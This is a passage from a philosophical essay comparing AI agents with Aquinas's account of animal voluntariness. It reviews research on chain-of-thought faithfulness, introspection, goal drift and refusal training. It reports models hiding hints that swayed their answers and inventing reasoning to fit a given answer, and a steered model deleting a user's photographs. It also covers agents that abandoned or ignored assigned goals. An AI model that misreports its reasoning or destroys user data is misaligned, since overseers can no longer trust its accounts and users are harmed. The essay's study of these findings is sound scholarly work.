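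Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* builds a philosophical account on the same idea. A system is goal-directed in a minimal sense if it aims for certain states in many situations and maintains them when they are disturbed. "Aims for" means only that attributing the goal to the system helps us predict, understand or control its behavior. Dung takes this idea from Dennett and adds that it requires no deeper cognitive state. A bacterium that avoids noxious substances and a chess program both qualify. A pocket calculator does not, because supposing that it wants correct sums adds nothing to our predictions.

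This minimal sense is closer to Aquinas's natural appetite, which even fire and plants have, than to apprehension. Dung's more demanding grade comes nearer to apprehension. He distinguishes habitual control, in which a system has learned which actions tend to be rewarded, from goal-directed control, in which it separately represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them. Psychologists test rats for this by teaching them to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, making the food unpleasant to them. A rat that presses less as soon as it returns must have linked the lever to that food and its value, while one that keeps pressing is acting only from habit. The CoinRun agent probably had only habitual control, since its training method gave it no model of what its actions bring about.

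Dung also reports the view of the philosopher Patrick Butlin. Reinforcement learning optimizes for total reward over time, so Butlin thinks it makes a system sensitive to things that are useful only as means to something later. If the system also has a model of what its actions bring about, he says it acts for reasons. Dung replies that this is merely goal-directed control, and that a system has reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on them. Even goal-directed control would exceed what Aquinas allows a sheep in one respect, because the system would represent how its acts relate to outcomes. But the definition of goal-directed control doesn't require the system to perceive or feel.

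The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton accept this consequence in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper updated in July 2026. They list seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, having goals, and learning when expectations fail, and they allow that a system can have each to a different extent. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it swims toward light and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner can map a room and check the floor for dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents of a humble sort, unlike a grain of sand that the current carries along a path similar to the larva's.

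They think that AI agents built on language models have these capacities to a much higher degree, although people still set most of their final goals. But they see little reason to believe that any existing AI agent has phenomenal consciousness, felt experience such as seeing a colour or being in pain. On their view, a system can represent a goal and pursue it without any experience. They place the larva and the vacuum cleaner at about the same level. Aquinas would have seen a large difference between them if the larva has even the sense of touch.

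### Why a statue cannot see

Aquinas took from Aristotle the idea that a sense receives the form of a thing without its matter, as wax takes the imprint of a ring without taking the gold. In his commentary on Aristotle's *De Anima* ("On the Soul"), he notes that this description is too broad, because air heated by a fire also takes on the fire's heat without its matter, yet air does not feel. He concludes that the difference is in how the form exists in what receives it. Heated air becomes hot, whereas an eye that sees a red wall has the colour without becoming red, in a way Aquinas calls "intentional". A knower is a thing that can have the forms of other things and still remain what it is.

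A network's representation of a goal square seems to fit this description, since the chip represents the square without becoming square. But Aquinas also says that the air between a wall and an eye has the wall's colour in an intentional way, though the air does not see. So even on his theory, carrying information about a thing is not enough for cognition. The models in which Ma and Rui found an unused rhyme at the line break are like the air in this respect. The comparison suits Gemma less well, because Gemma makes some use of the rhyme, but it is a further question whether that use amounts to perceiving.

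Aquinas holds that perceiving requires an organ. In the *Summa contra Gentiles*, book III, chapter 104, he applies this requirement to statues that magicians supposedly made speak and move. Among perishable things, he argues, only those that can sense can understand, and only those with touch can sense. Touch requires an organ with a balanced mixture of qualities, which stone, wax and metal lack, so a statue made of them cannot have a principle of life. Aquinas Online's *Robots*, a Thomist's answer to a reader who asked about artificial people, quotes this argument and applies it to computers.

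The idea that an organ of touch must be a balanced mixture comes from ancient physics. Touch detects hot and cold, wet and dry, and an organ that was already as hot as possible could not detect heat. The organ must therefore lie somewhere in the middle, just as a hand feels warmth only in things warmer than itself. Aristotle said plants do not feel because they lack this middle state. But skin detects warmth and pressure through nerve endings that respond to them, and engineers make metal and silicon sensors that do the same. The argument would fail if it rested only on the balanced mixture.

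Aquinas Online restates the reason more generally: artifacts are not made of material that can undergo the inner activity of cognition. This avoids the old physics but assumes what has to be shown. The part of the argument more worth keeping may be Aquinas's claim that touch is the most basic sense. An animal can live without sight or hearing, but touch informs it about its own body and about what can feed or injure it. The language models in these experiments have nothing like this. GPT-OSS-20B received its grid as text and lost nothing when it hit a wall. A robot with sensors all over its surface would come closer, but it would also need a body whose condition mattered to it.

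However intelligently the statue speaks, Aquinas infers that some other intelligent being, which he thinks is a demon, is speaking through it. A Thomist today could more easily credit a model's sentences to the people who wrote its training text. This explains well why the sentences make sense, but it explains less about how a model finds its way through a new grid, since nobody had written down that route. The Thomist would then have to fall back on Aquinas's answer about the hound, whose orderly hunting Aquinas credits to its maker.

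### "It knows not what it does"

The AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture argues from consciousness instead of organs. It holds that human words and actions are about something, and that the person who produces them understands what they are about. In its view an AI system lacks this "conscious interiority", so its words mean something only to those who read them. The group relies on the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a sealed room with an encyclopedia of Chinese phrases. The man cannot read Chinese, but he looks up the right characters to answer each question, and people outside think that someone in the room understands them. Searle concluded that handling symbols is not understanding. A common reply is that a robot could connect the symbols to things through cameras and limbs. Searle answered that this would only give the man more symbols to handle.

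The group also argues that current systems cannot represent causes or form hypotheses, citing a 2024 book by Gary Marcus and a 2021 book by Erik Larson. Those claims are about performance, so newer systems could provide evidence against them. The claim about interiority does not depend on performance, which is why the group rejects behaviourism, the view that psychology should study only behaviour, and Alan Turing's proposal that we may as well regard a machine as thinking if it can imitate human conversation.

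Much of this argument concerns human-level understanding, which a sheep also lacks. The group's remark that human agency goes beyond the material does not help distinguish a sheep from a machine, because Aquinas held that sensing is the act of a bodily organ. The claim that an AI system has no experience of anything does distinguish them. Aquinas has a place for experience, since he says that the common sense, which animals also have, perceives the acts of the other senses, as when someone sees that he sees. But he did not define apprehension by felt experience, and the group does not show that an AI system lacks such experience. Searle's argument, if it works, shows only that handling symbols does not guarantee understanding.

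### What would count as evidence

Dung would accept experimental evidence of goal-directedness. A system is minimally goal-directed if a goal predicts its behaviour well, as one does for the CoinRun agent. To test for goal-directed control, a researcher could change what an outcome is worth without retraining the system, as psychologists do with rats, and see whether the system's choices change immediately. Chai and Railton would add evidence that a system revises its expectations when events contradict them. They point out that we can probe a network in ways that we cannot probe another person. But on their view, even complete success would not settle whether the system has experiences.

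The AI Research Group names no observation that would reveal interiority in a machine. It says that a system with general intelligence would need to grasp time, space, causality and other people, as human beings do through bodily life and relationships. It adds that giving a system this grasp without conscious experience would be very hard. Aquinas Online takes the stricter view that anything that engaged in abstract thought would have a rational soul and be a person. Since only God creates rational souls, it could not be artificial.

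This principle concerns intellect, but apprehension needs only sense. Aquinas had two kinds of evidence that a sheep sees wolves: it has eyes like ours, and it runs away. AI agents increasingly provide behavioral evidence, and probes and interventions add evidence about their internal workings, which he never had for sheep. AI systems have no living sense organ, but Aquinas's reason for thinking that apprehension requires a balanced one no longer holds. Apprehension in his sense is therefore unproven in any AI system, whereas he argued that it was impossible in statues.

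## Does an AI system know its goal as a goal?

Aquinas's lion pursues the stag but cannot ask whether the stag is worth pursuing. An AI agent asked to repair a program may write that its goal is a working program, describe two possible repairs, prefer the one that changes less code, and add that it may have misread the request. Taken at face value, the agent is naming an end, comparing means to it and questioning its own judgment, all of which Aquinas denied to animals. But developers train models on text by people, who constantly write about their goals this way, so we first have to ask whether such sentences are connected to how the agent acts.

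### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A language model's "chain of thought" is the reasoning it writes before its answer. To test whether this reasoning reports what drives the answer, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a test by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their explanations. When it led them to a wrong answer, they still argued for that answer in detail.

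Chen and colleagues later planted hints such as "the answer is C" and counted how often a model admitted relying on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 openly available reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Across 498 questions, hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The rate of acknowledgment in those cases ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures of 2025 do not hold for every model. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognize the influence and then suppress it, though the gap may only show that training shapes the two kinds of text differently. Young also found that the percentages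 depend on the method of classification, with three methods giving rates up to 12.9 points apart for the same cases.

If a model doesn't mention a hint it used, that does not show that its written reasoning played no part in its answer. A man may let a friend's opinion sway him, leave it out of his reasons, and still have deliberated. It is stronger evidence against deliberation if a model writes its reasoning to fit an answer that something else has already settled. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model invented plausible steps towards an answer it had been given. The researchers could see this in a diagram of the model's internal computation, but not in the text. Models also make mistakes in their written steps and then give the right answer without correcting them, so some other computation must have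 produced it. They may also go on reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, which Boppana and colleagues, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), call "performative".

The same review notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes another study, which found that answers depend more on the written steps when a problem demands more computation, and in models tuned for reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by inserting an error into the reasoning and observing whether the rest follows from it. A written plan is most likely to matter in a task like a long repair, so a Thomist cannot dismiss an agent's plans as decoration.

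But a plan can steer an agent that does not understand it. Levy and colleagues suggest treating a chain of thought as a computational state that the model keeps outside itself, rather than as a message to a reader. When someone doing a long sum writes down the digit to carry, that digit affects the total but does not explain why anyone wants the total. The evidence on faithfulness therefore supports the claim that some AI agents work through means in writing, but leaves open whether they grasp them as means.

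### Can a model report its own states?

Judging one's own judgment requires some access to it. Models can describe their thoughts and intentions, but they could have learned to do this from human descriptions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four conditions for real introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. That dependence must not run through anything the model has already written, because an outsider could read that too. Fourth, the model must represent the state as its own, and not merely turn an impulse to say "love" into the word "love". This last condition is the closest to what Aquinas required, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it.

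In the main experiment, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the network while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard versions of the models never claimed to notice an injected thought in 100 trials. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

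In another experiment, on intention, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the representation of bread at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as its own and as intended. Its account of what it had meant depended on its earlier internal states and not only on the text, which is more than a sheep can do. Yet the model claimed a word it had not chosen, because the concept was present at the right moment. Aquinas would say that intending something means directing an act towards it, which requires more than having the idea present.

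*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect with a narrower question. The researchers gave three open models a text with ten labelled positions and either injected a concept at one position or left the network alone. The text was the same in both cases, and they scored only the first thing the model would output, so it could not learn anything from its own words. The models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for guessing. When nothing was injected, they correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials. One small group of network components influenced whether a model reported a change, and another influenced which position it gave. When the researchers redirected the second group to a different position, that position became the most frequent answer.

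Critics such as Singh and colleagues reply that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. Zou and colleagues count such detection as introspection if it meets Lindsey's conditions. Both can be right, because "introspection" has a broad meaning. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses it for any report that an internal state causes and that outsiders could not make without special access, and does not claim that models have a dedicated ability to monitor themselves. In Aquinas's terms, such detection is closer to the common sense, by which even an animal perceives that it is seeing, than to reason's review of its own judgments, since it does not involve asking whether a decision was good.

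Models do not report some of the internal states that change their behavior. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, studied a "pain direction", a pattern of activity that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and similar things. Whether it has anything to do with felt pain is a separate question. Ferrara added this pattern to open models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them what, if anything, had changed. The comparison trials used no injection, random disturbances of equal effect, or only the text the model had written under the injection.

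The two smaller models, one of them tested in two versions, gave 52,920 reports. In 106 of 108 conditions, every correct report of an injected emotion was one the model could have made from its own altered text. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did not name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials. When Ferrara kept the injection active during the question and answer, at about the strength earlier researchers had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. But the injected state was present, since a simple classifier could tell pain from sadness in the network's activity with 98% to 100% accuracy. It also affected behavior. Given a choice between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that switched on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with pain injected and in 16% to 29% with sadness injected.

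This is much like the condition Aquinas ascribed to animals, which act on their estimates without knowing what those estimates are based on. But Ferrara's models are small, and Lindsey's most capable models did best, so larger models might do better at Ferrara's task. Ferrara also trained small additions to the networks that reported the injected state correctly on every new task. The information was therefore available, and the networks could learn to report it. This skill barely carried over to states outside the training, which suggests that they learned to detect each state separately and did not gain a general ability to reflect.

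### Keeping and changing goals

A person who knows an end as an end can pursue one thing for the sake of another and drop it once it no longer serves. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested something close to this in a simulated stock market. They told each agent to maximize profit in the end, but first to minimize emissions as a means until a certain threshold had passed. The agent had to recognize that point for itself and switch. They measured how far it had strayed from the goal in force as

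drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T

where A is the money in stocks that serve that goal, B the money in stocks that serve the opposite goal, and T the total. An agent that invests everything as instructed scores 0, and one that does the reverse scores 1.

In an earlier study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), every agent but Claude 3.5 Sonnet strayed substantially after a switch of this kind. When asked at the end what their goal was, the agents that had strayed tended to name the wrong one. Menon and colleagues found that the newer agents consistently identified the new goal when the time came, and most of them strayed little in the last ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the goal but did not follow it well.

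More agents failed when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker model that had already strayed from its goal. Typically, the agents that failed put new money into profitable stocks and never sold the environmental stocks that the weaker model had bought. They resemble Aquinas's man who judges one way in general and another way when he acts, but a simpler explanation is that a long record of earlier choices makes a language model more likely to continue the same pattern. Several agents that had kept to their goal under direct pressure failed when given such a record.

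Aquinas does not think any animal can keep two goals in order and give up the lesser one on time, and the animal experiments did not clearly show this ability. The agents' instructions already ranked the goals, though. The agents recognized when a condition had come true, but they did not have to work out why anyone would want low emissions for the sake of profit.

### Can an AI refuse?

Aquinas thinks that a person can also decline an end. The AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture distinguishes people from AI systems most sharply on this point. It holds that an AI system can choose only the means, and can neither choose a different task nor refuse one that it has been "programmed to perform". People also deliberate about ends. The group gives the examples of people who adopt children, go on hunger strike or lay down their lives for their friends, and argues that such ends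 have no meaningful connection with one's own survival and reproduction.

Commercial language models, however, often refuse when a user asks for help with a crime, and they sometimes give a reason. If "the task" is whatever the user asks, the group's claim is false.

The obvious reply is that developers trained the model to refuse. Lindsey's study gives good evidence of this. Anthropic has "helpful-only" variants of its models. They start from the same pretrained network as the public versions but receive further training meant to minimize refusals, so developers decide how readily a model declines. Ferrara cites a finding that a single direction in the network's activity governs refusal in many chat models. Millière argued in 2025 that such training produces only surface habits, such as refusing certain prompts and repeating safety phrases. A model with these habits cannot reason through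 a new conflict between, say, honesty and avoiding harm, and attackers exploit such conflicts.

This reply defends the group's claim but also weakens it, because no refusal could ever count against the claim if models are doing what they were trained to do both when they comply and when they refuse. Training also cannot by itself disqualify a refusal, since parents train children to refuse things and we still call those refusals the children's own. For Aquinas, the source of an act may have causes of its own, as in the example of the lion and the stag.

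It matters more whether the system declines because it has found something wrong with the end. The group illustrates this with *Simulant*, a 2023 film about humanlike robots that developers have programmed never to harm people. The group says that a person who keeps the same rule follows it willingly. A model that refuses a request but complies when the user rewords it is more like the robots. It would be more like the person if it refused a harmful request unlike anything in its training, gave the harm as its reason, and actually refused for that reason. The studies of chains of thought show how hard that last condition would be to establish.

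Even an agent that keeps pursuing a goal against its instructions may not be refusing them. In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, the instructed goal changed from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers could not tell whether these models had missed the change or knowingly ignored it. The thinking version of Sonnet, which reasons before it acts, reliably adopted the new goal.

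### List's three conditions for free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks we should hold machines to the standard we already apply to people. A judge who holds someone responsible for a contract asks whether he was acting as competent adults normally do, and not sleepwalking or under a compulsion. The judge does not require that the person could break the laws of nature or that he formed his own character from nothing. List reduces this standard to three conditions, which he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will.

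Intentional agency means pursuing goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. For List, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how they are to be. If we can explain a system well by supposing that it has such states, we have evidence that it does. List borrows this method from Dennett but treats a successful explanation as a sign of agency, not as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive. Critics object that a language model may answer the same question differently for different users, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that representing the world accurately may help a model predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

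The condition of alternative possibilities requires that the agent could take more than one course of action. A computer running a deterministic program seems to fail this condition, because its complete state settles what comes next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose we describe an agent only by saying that it wants a working program and has found two repairs. Many hardware states fit this description, and some lead to one repair and some to the other. Both repairs are therefore possible at that level, even though each exact hardware state allows only one. List's reasoning implies that a weather system also has alternative possibilities, but his account excludes the weather because we do not need goals and choices to explain it. The condition of intentional agency therefore mostly determines which systems qualify.

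Causal control requires that the agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. List would not have raised his arm in a committee vote if he had not intended to vote yes, and he would have raised it whenever he intended to vote yes in similar circumstances. For an AI system, the question is whether its goals explain its acts better than a description of its algorithm does. Researchers can test this by changing an internal state and seeing whether the behaviour changes, though so far they have shown such control more clearly for a single planned word than for a goal.

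List denies that a chess computer has free will, though it considers every move and picks the best, which might seem to be enough on his account. His reason is that we can describe the computer just as well as a rule that takes each position to the next, with no mention of choice. He would ascribe free will to a system only if a description in terms of choice is clearly better, as it may be for AI systems too complex to explain in any other way.

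List's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines cannot choose. But it does not show that AI has more than the imperfect voluntariness Aquinas attributes to animals, because List's conditions do not require an agent to know its end as an end. He says an agent may evaluate its options by anything from slow deliberation to fast instinct, and he thinks it plausible that great apes have free will. By his conditions, Aquinas's hunting wolf would probably have it too. Free choice in Aquinas's sense requires an agent that can review its own evaluation. List leaves that ability to a richer kind of agency, which he thinks moral responsibility requires.

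### Adapting to new limits

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a more demanding test of whether a system is committed to a norm or only disposed to conform to it. Since he doubts that anyone will soon be able to read beliefs and desires off a neural network, he looks for a sign of commitment in behaviour. He starts with a goal, an environment and the constraints a system works under, such as a small memory. A system is "resource-rational" if it uses the strategy that best reaches the goal in that environment, among those possible under its constraints.

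The experimenter then changes the constraints from C to C′. A system has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards the goal if it switches to the best strategy in S(C′). A rule of thumb that works well for a chess program that looks five moves ahead may be a poor one when the program can look fifty ahead. A program that keeps the rule anyway lacks this capacity. If a system adapts to every change, its commitment to the goal is absolute. If it adapts only to some, the changes that defeat its commitment mark the limits of that commitment. Someone who eats meat only when starving is more committed to veganism than someone who also eats it out of politeness, because whatever defeats the first person's commitment also defeats the second's, but not vice versa.

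Fleig-Goldstein finds limited commitments of this sort in language models. If a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree, while GPT-4 kept answering 6. But many image generators asked for a room with no elephant drew an elephant, apologized when users pointed it out, and drew another. He concludes that current models have real but bounded commitments, which break down under conditions that would not trouble a person. The stock-trading agents fit this description, since most kept their goal under direct pressure but many lost it when they inherited another model's bad record.

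The test comes closer than List's to what Aquinas meant by knowing how means relate to an end, because a system passes only if it gives up a means that no longer works best. But the experimenter sets the goal, and the system never has to consider whether to have it. Fleig-Goldstein also attributes weak commitments to dogs that resist food on the table. He treats the difference between dogs and people as one of degree, whereas Aquinas saw a difference in kind.

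One of his distinctions does concern the end itself. Two vegans eat meat on a desert island, one thinking it wrong and the other thinking that the rule allows an exception for survival. If both gained more self-control, only the one who thought it wrong would stop. Menon and colleagues happened to run a similar test. When they told agents explicitly that the whole budget counted, including stocks the agents already held, GPT-5-mini stopped straying from the assigned goal, while most of the others improved little or not at all. Apparently, GPT-5-mini had been following a different version of the goal, and the others were failing to follow the one they had.

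### The good in general

A Thomist can accept all these results and still deny that any AI system knows its goal as a goal. To ask whether a stag is worth having, an agent needs a standard other than the stag. If that standard is another particular thing, such as meat, the same question arises about the meat. The agent can keep asking only if it has the general idea of good, which Aquinas reserves for an intellect. The AI Research Group makes the same point when it says that human goods are too varied for instinct, so people need a broad, abstract category of good that they then specify according to context.

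On this account, an agent comparing two repairs is like a lion choosing between two stags, since the user's request supplies the standard. A model can also write at length about whether repairing programs is worthwhile, and can call feasts, fasts and friendships "good". A Thomist will say that it is combining words in which people have expressed their grasp of the good. More fundamentally, Aquinas argues in the first part of the *Summa* that matter receives things only as individuals, so a power that knows things in general cannot be material. The group's remark that human agency goes beyond the material is part of the same argument.

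If the reply rests on this last argument, no behaviour could count against it. A machine that passed every test would still be material, so its success would need some other explanation. Failure would not prove much either, since Aquinas thinks a sleeping man or an infant has an intellect even when he shows no sign of it. The conclusion then depends only on whether a material thing can grasp anything general, which philosophers have to argue about on grounds other than behaviour.

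But Aquinas himself used behaviour as evidence when he compared swallows and bees with people. Language models write verse, repair programs and plan investments, and by that standard this range would rank them with reasoners. A Thomist can again credit the range to human authors. That answer is reasonable but empirical, so researchers could look for cases it does not cover.

Researchers could, for instance, give an agent a goal in an invented setting, then change the setting so that the goal no longer served its purpose, with nothing in the agent's instructions or training telling it to stop. If the agent stopped, gave this change as its reason, and did the same with many unrelated goals, its training on human text would explain less of the result. Researchers would still have to show, by changing the network's internal states, that one general evaluation made the agent stop in all these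 cases. Finding a switch that turns refusal on would not be enough, since a smoke alarm also responds the same way to many different fires without evaluating them.

The AI Research Group's claims about the failings of current systems are also empirical. If those failures are evidence that AI lacks an intellect, then success at the same things must be some evidence that it has one. A Thomist who rejects this can't use the failures as evidence either, and has to argue from the immateriality of the intellect alone.

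## In what sense could an AI system be called imperfectly voluntary?

Given the evidence, someone might say that an AI agent repairing a program acts voluntarily in the imperfect sense, as a sheep does when it runs from a wolf. Before we can decide whether this is true, we need to know whether it is meant literally. People also say that a car refuses to start on cold mornings, but they don't mean that the car has a will.

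According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy*, medieval logicians divided words into three kinds. Univocal words always keep the same sense, purely equivocal words have quite different senses, and analogical words have senses that differ but are related.

### Healthy medicine and smiling fields

Aquinas gives his own account of analogy in *Question 13. The names of God*, in the first part of the *Summa*. He needs one because people's words for God began as words for creatures. A man's wisdom is distinct from his essence and his existence, but Aquinas thinks God has no such distinctions, so "wise" cannot mean exactly the same thing for both. Nor can it have two unrelated meanings, because the word's meaning would then change partway through any argument from creatures to God. He concludes that the word is used analogically.

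Aquinas's standard example of an analogical word is "healthy." An animal is healthy in the primary sense, medicine is healthy because it causes the animal's health, and urine is healthy because it is a sign of that health. We can't explain the last two uses without mentioning the animal's health. For Aquinas, a word is analogical when its primary meaning is part of the definition of its other meanings.

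Metaphors have the same mark. A flowering field "smiles" because its beauty resembles that of a human smile, and God is a "lion" because he shows strength in his works as a lion does in its own. Aquinas separates metaphor from literal speech by looking at what the word means. "Stone" means a material thing, so God can be a stone only by metaphor, while "good" and "living" have no such limit in their meaning and apply to him literally. He adds that a word applies properly to whatever has all that the word means. A brave man has only part of what "lion" means, so he is a lion metaphorically.

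These remarks suggest that "voluntary" applies to AI agents only by metaphor if its meaning includes something no machine can have, or if the agents have only part of what it means.

### The likeness that animals have

Aquinas does not seem to be speaking metaphorically when he calls animals voluntary. The English can suggest a metaphor because it says animals share in will "by way of likeness," and question 13 treats sharing part of a word's meaning "by similitude" as metaphor, as when a brave man is called a lion. But the Latin in question 13 is *similitudo*, while the article on animals has *convenientia*, or agreement. A sheep's act also meets the whole definition of a voluntary act, even though the sheep's knowledge of its end is incomplete.

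Aquinas distinguishes a word's origin from its meaning, so it does not matter that "voluntary" comes from the word for will. He believed that stones got their Latin name, *lapis*, from hurting the foot, but he did not think that everything that hurts the foot is a stone. Similarly, he says in question 18 that people chose the word "life" because of a visible feature, self-movement, but that it signifies a substance that moves itself by nature. Running water appears to move itself, but it is not alive.

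An AI agent's behavior looks voluntary. It changes course when a repair fails, and it states its goals. In some respects the agent is like another of Aquinas's examples, an animal in a painting. He says that the word "animal" is not purely equivocal when people use it for the picture. Similarly, a model's sentences about its goals resemble human ones because developers trained it on what people wrote. The comparison fits the agent's actions less well, because a painted hunter never catches a stag, whereas the agent may really repair the program.

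For an AI system to be voluntary on the same ground as animals, it would need some kind of knowledge that moves it toward an end, and it would have to act from an inclination of its own.

### The AI agent beside the arrow and the sheep

In this table, "yes" and "no" follow Aquinas's account, and "disputed" marks a point on which philosophers disagree or the evidence is inconclusive.

| | Inner principle | Life | Apprehension of the end | Sensitive appetite | Means known as means | Judgment of its own judgment |
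|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Clock | Disputed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sheep | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trained dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| AI agent | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether a clock or an AI agent has an inner principle is disputed. Neither has one on George's argument about artifacts, but a functionalist could grant one to anything whose internal states explain what it does. Unlike the sheep, the trained dog has learned rules. De Haan denies that animals grasp such rules as rules, but MacIntyre's argument that dolphins act for reasons could extend to a clever dog.

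Experiments could help settle the other disputes about the AI agent. Researchers have not yet shown that a represented goal steers a model, that the model understands the steps it writes as means to an end, or that it can review its own decisions.

In Ferrara's experiments, adding a "pain" pattern to a model changed its choices, but this may not count against the "no" under sensitive appetite. In question 6 Aquinas calls this appetite the power of a bodily organ, so a pattern of activity on a chip may have some of the effects of fear or anger without being an appetite in his sense.

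However the disputes turn out, the AI agent's row cannot match the sheep's or the dog's. Its row is the same as the arrow's if every dispute goes against it. If every dispute goes in its favour, it has everything an adult human has except life and sensitive appetite, which is true of no other row. It would then seem to deliberate without sensing or desiring. Aquinas did believe that angels know and will without senses, but he thought that they were alive and that their wills were their own.

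Lacking life and senses would not by itself rule out voluntary action, because Aquinas's definition mentions neither. But voluntary action does require an appetite, because Aquinas identifies its inner principle with the powers of knowing and desiring. Of his three kinds of appetite, natural appetite follows no knowledge in the thing that has it, and sensitive appetite needs a living organ, which an AI system lacks. The only remaining candidate is the will, and a being with a will can act with perfect voluntariness. On Aquinas's scheme, then, an AI agent might be fully voluntary or not voluntary at all, but it could not be imperfectly voluntary as animals are.

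A defender of the comparison with animals could avoid this conclusion only by adding a fourth appetite, an inclination that follows what a system represents but depends on neither sense nor intellect. Trained agents may have such an inclination. Aquinas had little reason to consider it, because everything he believed could apprehend an end was alive.

### Voluntary by analogy

One kind of analogy already applies to AI agents. Medicine is called healthy, although it has no health in it, because it causes health in an animal. Similarly, someone could call an agent's repair voluntary because it carries out what a user voluntarily asked for. A Thomist could accept this, but the arrow's flight would be voluntary in the same sense, because it carries out what the archer wanted.

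Aquinas means more than this when he calls animals voluntary, since the sheep itself has the apprehension and the desire. He makes a similar point about God. If "God is good" meant only that God causes good things, he argues, we could equally say that God is a body, because God causes bodies too. He holds that the goodness is really in God. Anyone who puts AI agents in the same class as sheep needs an analogy of this stronger kind, in which the agent itself has the quality the word names.

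Aquinas also gives the example of sight, which people attribute to the mind as well as the eye because understanding is in the mind as sight is in the eye. A defender could similarly say that an AI agent's representation of its goal and its trained tendency to pursue it are related to its acts as the sheep's perception of danger and its fear are related to its flight. This is the best case for a true analogy, and it allows for large differences between a sheep and a machine.

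But matching relations are not enough, because the metaphor of a smiling field has them too, with flowers being to the field as a smile is to a face. The analogy with AI is literal only if the agent really has its own apprehension and inclination. Whether it has either is disputed, so for now the claim that AI agents are voluntary by analogy is a hypothesis.

### Voluntary as a manner of speaking

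Many people would say that talk of what an AI agent wants is only a convenient metaphor. The best-known account of why it is convenient is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants. This works well for a chess computer, whose next move we can often guess by asking which move would help it win. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Dennett counted computers among the "intentional systems" and held that a moral agent must be an intentional system, though not every intentional system is a moral agent. Spiegel suggests that AI agents could have a moral status similar to that of infants and complex animals.

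Dennett would not accept that talk of what an AI agent wants is only metaphor. Saying that an agent wants the tests to pass helps us predict what it will do when one fails, whereas saying that a field smiles doesn't help us predict anything. He also thought that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it really is a believer, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has beliefs.

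Aquinas's metaphors can be informative too. A believer can learn something about God's works from hearing God called a lion, although God is not a lion. So predictive success does not show that a description is literal. It also cannot settle the disputes in the table, because the stance predicts the behavior of both a sheep and a chess program, although only the sheep is afraid.

Aquinas and Dennett disagree about whether it matters where the order in a thing's behaviour comes from. Aquinas attributed the hound's apparent reasoning to the art of its maker. Dennett held that human purposes come from natural selection, which has no purposes, so having an outside source cannot make a machine's purposes less real. Aquinas could accept part of this, since he allows that the source of a voluntary act can itself be caused. But he would still require the order to pass through the agent's own knowledge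 and desire, and successfully predicting the agent's behaviour does not show that this happens.

A case in Question 13 helps clarify this disagreement. Aquinas says that when a pagan calls an idol God and a Catholic denies it, they contradict each other because both use "God" to mean the true God. If the pagan meant only that people think the idol is God, he would be right and the Catholic could agree. Similarly, someone who says that AI agents act voluntarily may be wrong, but is probably right if they mean only that it helps to treat the agents as if their actions were voluntary, which is a much weaker claim.

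### A name of its own

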